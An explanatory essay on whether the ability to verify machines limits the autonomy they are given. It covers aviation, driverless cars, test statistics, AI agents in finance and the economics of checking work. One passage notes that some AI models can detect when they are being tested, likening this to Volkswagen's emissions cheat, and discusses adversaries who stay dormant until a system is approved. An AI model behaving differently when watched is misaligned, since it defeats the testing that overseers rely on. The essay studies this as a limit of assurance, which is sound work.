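# Does the ability to verify machines limit how much autonomy they are given?

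## What does it mean to verify a machine and to grant it autonomy?

Many institutions, including regulators, armies, hospitals and banks, keep a person in charge of work that a machine can already do. Their reasons include law, cost, habit and the wish to have someone who can answer for mistakes. Another possible reason is that nobody has yet shown the machine to be safe enough. On this view, a more capable machine will not get more autonomy until someone can produce evidence that it is safe enough. Engineers call much of the work of producing this evidence verification. The claim that verification limits machine autonomy goes back at least to a 2010 US Air Force report.

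Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can do more than it is allowed to do. A passenger can start it with one button, and it can also start itself when a pilot stops responding. It then takes over the controls, picks an airport, announces itself by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the system in 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) found only one recorded activation outside tests. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, on 20 December 2025, and Autoland flew it to an airport near Denver. Yet the FAA forbids pilots to use Autoland in normal operations, so a healthy pilot has to land the aircraft by hand or with less capable aids.

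### The basic terms

*Capability* means what a system can do, whether or not anyone has shown how reliably it does it. Autoland has been able to land an aircraft unaided since early 2016, when Garmin completed its first fully automated landing. *Delegated autonomy* means the range of actions an institution lets a machine take without a person deciding or approving each one. Autoland had no delegated autonomy outside Garmin's own tests until 2020, and since then it has had it only for emergencies.

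An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy for agents in finance: an agent may assist, recommend, act with approval, or act autonomously. An agent that only summarises a loan applicant's file leaves the decision to a human reviewer. If a bank gave the same agent the authority to refuse the loan, the bank would have to explain and defend the refusal. It would therefore need different evidence, even though the agent's capability had not changed.

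*Verification* is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. If the requirements for Autoland include staying on the runway centreline in a crosswind, a series of crosswind landings helps to verify the system. In discussions of AI, the word often means any checking of a system's behaviour or output. *Validation* is checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use. Garmin had designed Autoland for a cockpit in which nobody could fly, but on the December 2025 flight the two King Air pilots were conscious, had put on their oxygen masks, and chose to leave it running. The Air Current reports that one of them complained over the radio of being able to talk only on the emergency frequency. The landing succeeded, but the designers had given little thought to what a conscious pilot would want, and Garmin is now revisiting some of its assumptions.

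*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on robots, distinguishes assurance from capability because a high success rate on a task does not establish that the robot kept to every constraint. A delivery robot may bring the right parcel nearly every time but cross a forbidden area on some trips.

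Engineers often present assurance as a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. Garmin's safety case for Autoland began from the premise that the crew could no longer fly, in which case even a landing system that sometimes fails saves lives. The company had in mind accidents like the 1999 Learjet crash that killed all six people aboard, nearly four hours after the pilots fell silent.

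The premise mattered because it lowered the *standard of proof*, the amount of evidence an institution demands before it grants a given degree of autonomy. The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours, and their automatic landing systems need double or triple redundancy. These are demands on the machine, but a stricter safety target also takes more evidence to demonstrate. Garmin judged that the full requirements would put the system out of reach for most owners of small aircraft, and the FAA and its European counterpart generally accepted lower ones for emergency use. Neither the FAA nor Garmin has told The Air Current which requirements the regulators relaxed.

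An *operating domain* is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds or tasks, in which a system may act. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes part of Autoland's operating domain. The system looks for an airfield within 200 nautical miles, or less if fuel is short, and is unlikely to choose one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year or needs a steep approach. Finally, *assurance capacity* is the methods, data, people, time and institutions available to produce assurance. Certifying Autoland took a lot of it. Several divisions of the FAA worked on the certification, and approval came six years after Garmin started flight tests in 2014, though some of that time went into building the system.

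### The claim of 2010

Werner Dahm, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, stated the thesis early and clearly in *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), a plan for two decades of military research. The report's largest theme was that autonomous systems could save manpower and act faster than people. Dahm wrote that, from a purely technical perspective, methods already existed to take autonomy far beyond the levels in use, but the Air Force lacked a way to verify and validate the results. That lack, he wrote, "prevents all but relatively low levels of autonomy from being certified for use". He called certifiable trust in autonomous systems the greatest technical barrier of the near and middle term.

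His reason was the number of situations such a system can meet. Dahm described highly adaptive machines as "near-infinite state systems": they can face so many different inputs that engineers can test only an insignificant fraction of them. Some arithmetic makes the point. A machine with 20 sensors, each with ten distinguishable readings, can meet 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and at a million tests per second it would take about three million years to try them all. If the machine also adapts, its response depends on what it has met before, so testers would have to cover histories as well as moments. (Even a modest failure rate takes a great many trials to rule out, which is a separate, statistical problem.)

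A machine can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be verifiable. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, far more than the machine with 20 sensors, but engineers can prove it correct because one simple rule covers every case. An adaptive machine in an open environment usually has no such rule, so a tester who has seen it behave well in one situation can conclude little about how it will behave in the next.

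Dahm drew a similar lesson in an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Over the Horizons* (2011). He ruled out "brute force" testing and said that designers would have to build software from the start to test itself. He added that the problem would become much more manageable "if we're willing to take on a tiny amount of risk", which means that the barrier depended partly on how much proof the institution required. The 2010 report implies the same, since Dahm warned there that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without certifying them at all.

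Engineers soon adopted the claim. *Trust and Certification of Autonomous Systems*, by researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, treated it as well established and proposed replacing exhaustive tests with mathematical proofs and with safeguards that act while the system runs. A decade after Dahm, *Towards a Framework for Certification* (2020) addressed the still-open question of how a regulator could certify an unmanned aircraft for autonomous use in civilian airspace. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, which is consistent with Dahm's guess that the methods might take "a decade or more".

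None of this measures how much the lack of verification limited autonomy. Dahm was writing to influence research funding, and a barrier that research could remove suited that purpose. He was also less sure of the machines than the famous sentence suggests. In the report's section on the shift from control to autonomy, he called for unattended systems with reliable functions "far greater than is possible today". He also expected humans to keep control of strike decisions for the foreseeable future, and did not make that depend on verification. The report is best read as a senior engineer's informed judgement of what the main obstacle was.

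### What "bottleneck" means here

Calling verification a bottleneck means that people would give a machine more autonomy if they had better evidence about it and nothing else changed, but not if only its capability improved.

Let C be the highest level of autonomy that a machine could exercise safely enough, E the highest level that the available evidence supports under the institution's standard of proof, and A the level the institution grants. Sound evidence will seldom support more autonomy than the machine can safely handle, so E is normally at or below C. If E is far below C and A follows E, the lack of evidence is limiting the machine's autonomy. More testing could then raise A without any change to the machine, while improving the machine alone would not. If E has already reached C, more tests would only confirm the machine's limits, and safely granting more autonomy would require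 a better machine.

The comparison holds the standard of proof and the operating domain fixed. An institution can raise E without new tests by relaxing its standard, and it can reduce the evidence it needs by confining the machine to an easier domain. Garmin and the FAA did both with Autoland.

Han applies a version of the same idea to banks. The "verifiability gap" is the verification that a given degree of authority requires minus the verification available, or zero if enough is available. Han predicts that as capability rises, delegated autonomy will level off when the available verification can't support more, and that it will level off lower for tasks with higher stakes. Han uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean that an auditor can explain and reconstruct a decision after the fact. In one experiment, a routine update to a credit model moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough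 to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the earlier refusal, and a more capable model would not have helped. The experiments test whether decisions stay reproducible, and Han leaves it to later research to test the prediction that banks withhold authority when they lack evidence.

It is easy to confuse the descriptive claim that institutions make A follow E with the normative claim that they should never let A exceed E. An engineer can accept the normative claim and still expect companies to ignore it. Much recent writing on AI agents makes only the normative claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a test of "justified delegation", under which a system earns broader authority by showing competence, staying within its authorisation, leaving evidence of what it did and returning to a safe state when its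 assumptions fail. The paper explicitly presents this test as a criterion for decisions, not an empirical law. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) similarly argues that better recommendations do not by themselves justify letting a system change a computer network.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect firms to deploy machines without checking their work. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the work rises because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. The paper concludes that this bottleneck "does not stop deployment", because firms skip the check and let hidden risks build up. If so, verification limits how much autonomy is safe but has much less influence on how much autonomy machines get. This result comes from a model, not from data on deployments,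 but it is the most direct way the descriptive claim could be false.

### What would count for and against it

A case supports the thesis that verification limits autonomy if a capable machine has to wait for permission to act on its own, then gets it soon after there is evidence that it works, with little change to the machine in between. The support is stronger if the permission covers only the conditions tested, so that a machine tested in dry weather is approved for dry weather, and is approved for rain only after tests in rain. A delay alone is weak evidence, because the machine may be waiting on a legislature, a purchasing department or a trade union.

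Two kinds of observation count against the thesis. The first is permission without evidence, or unverified deployment, where A is above E. The second is refusal despite evidence, where A stays below E for some other reason. According to The Air Current, people remain responsible for flight control in ordinary operations as much because of culture and regulation as because of technical limits. To the extent that this is right, better verification would not change the arrangement. A regulator can also make the first kind hard to recognise by treating weak evidence as strong, for example by accepting a large set of test results that do not justify the permission. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that this is common in AI governance, where rules assume verification methods that only partly exist.

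A programme in Utah can look like autonomy that depends on verification or like autonomy granted without it. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a chatbot called Doctronic that renews patients' prescriptions. In the first phase human doctors review every order, and as of July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The thesis predicts this kind of staged permission. But the state launched the programme by waiving its own laws, the board that oversees it has five AI specialists and no doctors, and in March eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt. The first phase is a real test only if the results of the doctors' reviews decide when the reviews stop.

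### Missing evidence or a missing ability

The hardest problem in applying any of this is telling why a machine has not been shown to be safe. It may be safe enough, but nobody can demonstrate it yet, or it may be unsafe. The two cases look alike from outside, and only the first supports the thesis that the ability to verify machines limits their autonomy.

Autoland supports the thesis less strongly than it first appears to. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that the system cannot detect or avoid other aircraft, does not respond to collision alerts and will not abandon a landing if something blocks the runway. These faults are tolerable when the pilot has collapsed and a mayday call has warned everyone nearby, but they would be dangerous in everyday traffic, and testing would not fix them. When the FAA approved Autoland in 2020, a Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for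 routine landings would be "much tougher" to certify. The magazine added that fully automated flight in small aircraft still needed breakthroughs in sensing and avoiding other traffic. The ban on normal use therefore reflects missing functions as well as thinner evidence.

The best way to tell whether evidence or capability held a machine back is to look at what changed between refusal and approval. If regulators approved the same design once new data or a new method of analysis became available, evidence was the constraint. If engineers first had to add a sensor or rewrite the control software, capability was the constraint. Often both played a part, because testing uncovers faults that engineers then repair. For a machine that regulators still refuse, there is no approval to compare with, and any estimate of its safety rests on the same incomplete evidence that led to the refusal.

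## How much testing does it take to show that a machine is safe?

A thousand tests without a failure do little to distinguish a machine that fails once in a million uses from one that fails once in ten thousand. The first will almost certainly pass them all, but the second will too, about nine times out of ten. The rarer the failure an institution is worried about, the longer the failure-free record it needs.

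### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rates that would make a clean run surprising, in the sense that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate solves

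(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of p with the same confidence therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

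If an AI agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious error, there is 95% confidence that its rate of serious errors is below 0.3%. If a company then gave it a million tasks a day, the test result would still be compatible with almost 3,000 serious errors a day.

The 95% confidence level means that a machine with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the machine is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

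The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the trials resemble real use, that the tester notices every failure and that nobody changes the machine during testing. It also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand trips down one street on dry mornings reveal less than a thousand trips on different roads. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce "dangerously optimistic" claims. Finally, the rule applies only if no failures occur. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs almost 60% more trials to support the same claim.

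Improving the machine makes it more likely to pass this test but does not shorten the test. In a test of 3/p trials, a machine that fails at rate p has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. One that fails half as often has a 22% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

### Airliners and cars

The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime. A critical system that only just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet. Because an airliner has many such systems, they did not find the target unreasonable.

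Under the rule of three, an aircraft type would have to fly about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once per billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 342,000 years to do this, and a thousand aircraft would need roughly 342 years.

The numbers for cars are smaller, though still discouraging. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

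That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the cars fail 20% less often than human drivers. The last calculation requires the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
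|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If a car were only 5% less deadly than human drivers, demonstrating this would take 215 billion miles instead of the 11 billion. A large safety advantage is much easier to demonstrate than a small one, so verification depends partly on capability, and engineers can reduce the testing needed to some extent by building a safer car.

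Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars because no known fleet in 2016 was larger. On the same schedule, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a company is unlikely to run that many cars before it is allowed to carry paying passengers, so the evidence would come too late to justify that permission.

### Why life-critical software resists measurement

Engineers have long looked for ways to demonstrate such reliability with less testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the main proposals and rejected them. Their example was a control system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. A tester with one copy of a system that only just met this requirement would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies,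 the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

One proposal was to test a program, repair each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 over six repairs. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. Even if the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find, because frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000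 years of running.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then calculate a tiny failure rate without having to observe it in tests. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

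Testing is a poor way to check whether software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

Systems that act rarely but are quick to test are an exception. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would cover as many inputs as it would handle in the 1.14 million years above. Few machines that control vehicles or aircraft work this way.

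Butler and Finelli's argument is compatible with life-critical software being safe. A program may already meet its target even though its makers cannot learn this from tests. In that case, C, the autonomy a machine could safely exercise, is well above E, the autonomy that the evidence supports.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end and asked what a clean record allows one to expect next. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and that an observer starts out regarding every value of λ as equally plausible. After t clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density te<sup>−λt</sup>, which favours low rates. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving a further s hours is e<sup>−λs</sup>. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

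P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s).

A machine that has run for t hours without failing has only even odds of running another t hours without failing. A thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand, so getting even odds of a billion failure-free hours first takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. This is consistent with the rule of three, which excludes only failure rates above about 3/t. A machine that fails once every t hours on average still has a 37% chance of running t hours without failing.

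The formula gives a higher chance of avoiding failure over shorter periods. After t hours without failure, the chance of running for another t/10 hours without one is 10/11, or about 91%. This is an argument for putting a machine into service in stages, each short compared with the record before it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a formal version of this for driverless cars, in which safe operation in one stage supports a prediction for the next. The drawback is that the public bears some of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

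Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that real observers seldom start out so ignorant. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance, so the test raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

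### What can replace test hours

If prior belief matters this much, good evidence from elsewhere should shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates by how much. The assessor states only the beliefs he or she can defend, such as 90% confidence that a driverless car is a hundred times less deadly than human drivers. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only slightly deadlier than a human driver, which makes the failure hard to detect in testing.

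The assessor in this example starts with 90% confidence in the car, or odds of nine to one, and wants 95%, or odds of nineteen to one. The road test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs a 171-fold improvement, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

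Less testing is needed, but only if the initial 90% can be justified. A car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so most of the assurance comes from that initial figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could be based on a relatively simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

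A developer's track record justifies less prior confidence than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who knows only that a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts. The expected probability that the next system will succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure, which is far too high for an airliner. Mathematical proofs can cover every input, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining a good development process with a long test without failures helps, though Littlewood and Strigini judged that it does not help dramatically. Aviation regulators still rely on evidence about process, partly because they have nothing better. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability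 because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Common failures can also serve as a proxy for rare ones. Reported crashes are about 170 times as frequent as deaths, so 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to show that a machine matches the human crash rate. But to conclude anything about deaths, one must assume that the machine has the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. A computer that never gets distracted might avoid nearly all parking scrapes and still drive at full speed into an obstacle that any person would have seen. Companies also like to see human drivers take over from the software less often. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but not for safety claims.

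Using a proxy is riskier still when the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad studied records that count failures without separating them by type. A safety monitor fails both when it brakes for no reason and when it misses a real danger, but the consequences are very different. They found that an assessor who doesn't know which type of failure occurred can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

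Developers can test a driverless car over far more miles in simulation than on roads. By 2020 Waymo, a driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. Engineers can also make dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If simulated pedestrians step into the road 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting collision counts as a thousandth of one. The accuracy of the estimated collision rate depends on how well the engineers know how pedestrians behave and how often they step out. If real pedestrians do something that simulated ones never do, the simulation doesn't test how the car responds to it, however many miles are simulated.

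Designers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protective systems must provide the remaining safety. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is often feasible. This approach requires extra equipment, and an institution that wants a machine to replace the other safeguards cannot use it.

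### Why an update weakens old evidence

All these calculations assume the machine is finished, but engineers keep changing it, often because testing has revealed a fault. Removing that fault should make the machine safer, but the repair may introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. They also cited evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

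Statisticians have tried to work out how much of a machine's old safety record still counts after a change, since discarding it each time would be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues imagined that a car had completed its 69 million miles without a death and that the company then replaced it with a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no deadlier than the old one, it needs no further road tests. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original distance.

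The last figure is counterintuitive because the assessor has to do more work despite having more information than at the start. The assessor began with a strong belief that the original car met its design goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. A company that wants to reuse old evidence therefore needs good reasons to think that an update did no harm. Such reasons are harder to find for a large neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in unexpected places.

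A change in surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through winter and is about to drive in the same city in summer. Even with an assessor 90% confident that summer would be no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provided only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. The paper assumes the car itself stays the same and leaves the case where its software also changes to later work.

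### When trials do not resemble use

Recent research applies related statistics to language models. A model can answer the same question harmlessly 999 times and harmfully the next, so researchers estimate a probability of harm for each question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the riskiest questions in a small test set to forecast how bad the worst cases will become when a model answers far more questions. Nobody can test billions of questions in advance, but the paper suggests that its trend lines could extend that far. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here, because a curve that fits the observed range may not hold beyond it. The paper proposes checking whether the test set captures the extremes.

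In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from a random 30% of 7,725 prompts closely predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The prompts were made by paraphrasing 309 questions 25 times each. The result is encouraging, but the test was modest in scale, and the two groups were bound to be similar because they came from the same pool. Real users may ask things that are not in that pool.

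An adversary can deliberately make the inputs a machine receives in use differ from those it was tested on. Suppose that one input in a trillion makes a machine do something dangerous. Random testing will almost never find that input, and it may never matter in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers it can supply it every time, so the failure rate measured in random trials no longer indicates the risk.

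A machine can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, and some AI models can now detect when they are being tested. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the cars, because the software would have reduced pollution each time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can limit later harm if an attacker can stay inactive until the system is approved and nobody checks it afterwards. An institution worried about this has to keep monitoring the machine in service and be able to withdraw its approval.

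## Why might verification limit delegation more than capability does?

Testing a machine thoroughly enough to trust it costs money, and an institution has to weigh that cost against what the machine would save. When a failure would do great harm, the institution may gain more from cheaper testing than from a more capable machine.

### The delegation decision

Suppose that letting a machine act without a person's approval is worth b dollars per task, in saved wages or faster service, and that each failure does h dollars of harm. Nobody knows the true failure rate, but the evidence supports an upper bound, u. If the institution also spends c dollars on checking each task, delegation makes sense when

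b > u × h + c.

Better capability helps only if it lowers u, and u depends on the evidence. Even a flawless machine has a u of about 3% after 100 trials.

Suppose each task brings a benefit of $50, each failure does $100,000 of harm, and nobody will check the machine's routine work, so c is zero. Delegation then requires u to be below 50/100,000, or 1 in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. If an expert charges $20 to check each trial, the test costs $120,000.

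Suppose the machine really fails only once in 100,000 tasks. The expected harm is $1 per task, so the institution would gain $49 on each task it delegated. It cannot know this without the test, so it still has to spend the $120,000. An engineer who made the machine ten times as reliable would add 90 cents to the value of each task and raise the chance of passing the test from 94% to 99%, but the test would cost the same. Halving the price of a check would save $60,000.

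The test generally takes about 3h/b trials, whatever the machine's true failure rate. Capability still matters, because a machine that fails once in 1,000 tasks causes $100 of expected harm per task, twice the benefit, so it should not act alone.

An institution with enough tasks can earn back the $120,000 quickly. At $49 a task, that takes about 2,450 tasks, which a large bank might handle in a day and a small clinic in several years. The institution can also run the trials on real work. If a reviewer can catch every error for $20, each reviewed task still earns $30 while the evidence accumulates. This stops working when a proper check costs more than the $50 the task is worth.

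Part of the expense comes from the standard of proof. An institution could use the expected failure rate instead of the 95% bound if it initially considered every failure rate equally likely and cared only about the average outcome. After n trials without a failure, the expected rate is 1/(n + 2), so about 2,000 trials would be enough, at a cost of $40,000.

### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

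*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, extends this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In their model every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the computing power and knowledge available, so it falls as these grow. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

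The wait to learn the outcome may be milliseconds when a compiler catches an error, or years for a venture capital investment. Catalini, Hui and Wu count the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour on the review, because somebody remains answerable for the result until the outcome is known. Experience lowers this cost because it often lets an expert foresee the outcome.

Automating a task saves money when it costs less than paying a human to do it. Checking the task is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget, the most an institution will pay to confirm that the task was done correctly. These two thresholds divide work into four zones.

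| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A short piece of code that a programmer can run and inspect belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, while an AI-written codebase so large that a line-by-line audit would cost too much belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone.

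The model's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can cheaply do 40 out of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, the gap is negative, although some of the 40 may be tasks that people can't afford to check. In the simplified version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the number that agents can cheaply do, to 80. People can still afford to check only 50, so at least 30 tasks are now in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the work cheaply but people can't afford to check it.

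Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect checking to become more expensive, because junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work. If agents take over half of that work and no other training replaces it, the long-run stock of experience in their economic model halves and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. As evidence, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure only measures employment, and it will take years to learn whether these occupations end up with fewer people who can check the work.

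### Why firms might deploy without checking

The four zones describe which tasks people can afford to check, but not what firms will do with the tasks that are too expensive to check. The core of the model assumes that firms automate every task that is cheap to automate, whether or not anyone can check it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue for this assumption in a later part of the paper, which they present as a sketch. In their model, a firm chooses the verification budget that minimizes the cost of checking plus the share of the harm it will bear through lawsuits, fines, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. The budget approaches zero as that share approaches zero.

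Suppose the company in the example would bear only 1% of the $100,000 harm, or $1,000. Under the delegation inequality, it could then tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 20, which takes 60 clean trials to demonstrate and costs $1,200. A machine that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass this test 94% of the time. On average, the company would then gain $49 per task, while other people would lose $99.

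Competition adds to the pressure to automate review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the review queue will limit how fast software companies can deliver if they insist on human review, and recommends that AI agents take over. Catalini, Hui and Wu think this would create false confidence, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Their model represents this danger as a penalty, which they assume is large but do not measure.

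The formula for the verification budget leaves out the extra revenue that checked work can bring in. Customers who can recognise reliable work will pay more for it, which gives a firm a reason to check even if no court would hold it liable. Catalini, Hui and Wu discuss such a premium elsewhere in the paper and argue that careful firms lose out when buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked. The prediction that firms will deploy unverified work therefore depends on whether customers can recognise checked work, as well as on who pays for the harm.

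One of their historical examples also fits the explanation poorly. In 2021 the pricing algorithm behind Zillow Offers, a house-buying business, overvalued homes. The risk built up on Zillow's own balance sheet, so the company had a strong financial reason to check the algorithm. Slow feedback explains this case better than harm to outsiders does.

The paper does not estimate any of its cost curves from data. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an MIT business school article about the paper, Murray writes that companies often ship AI-generated code that nobody can realistically review in full, but gives no figures.

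### Han's authority ceiling

Han predicts that autonomy in finance will level off at what a bank can verify. A bank that refuses a loan may have to justify the decision to the applicant immediately and to an examiner six months later. If it cannot, the lack of evidence harms the bank that granted the machine its authority, even if the refusal was right.

Han supports the theory with four studies of how such evidence gets lost. For the first, Han wrote 32 cases in lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management, and gave them to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases chose the same actions in every case. Each of the later two chose a more cautious action than the original in three cases, such as holding a share instead of buying it. Anthropic had also withdrawn a setting that controls randomness, which a bank might need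 to rerun an old decision.

The second study kept the model fixed and changed how many agents worked on a case. With randomness switched off, a single agent and a team of ten each made the same decision every time they repeated a case, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. With randomness on, a team of forty flagged all eight money-laundering cases for investigation, although a single agent had cleared some of them.

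The third study examined the credit-model update that left an auditor unable to reproduce an earlier refusal. The update barely affected the model's overall accuracy but changed 23 of 1,937 decisions. Keeping a copy of the old model is an easy fix, so a bank could support more delegation here without improving the model.

The fourth study used 32 real credit applications. With randomness switched off, one small language model reproduced its decisions and complete records exactly. It approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit model had refused.

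The studies are small, and most of the multi-agent tests used models far weaker than the best available. They show that evidence about a decision can disappear while capability stays the same or improves, but none of them observes a bank deciding how much authority to grant. The fourth also suggests how a limit based on verification could fail, because a bank that relied on the reproducibility score would give authority to a system that approves everyone.

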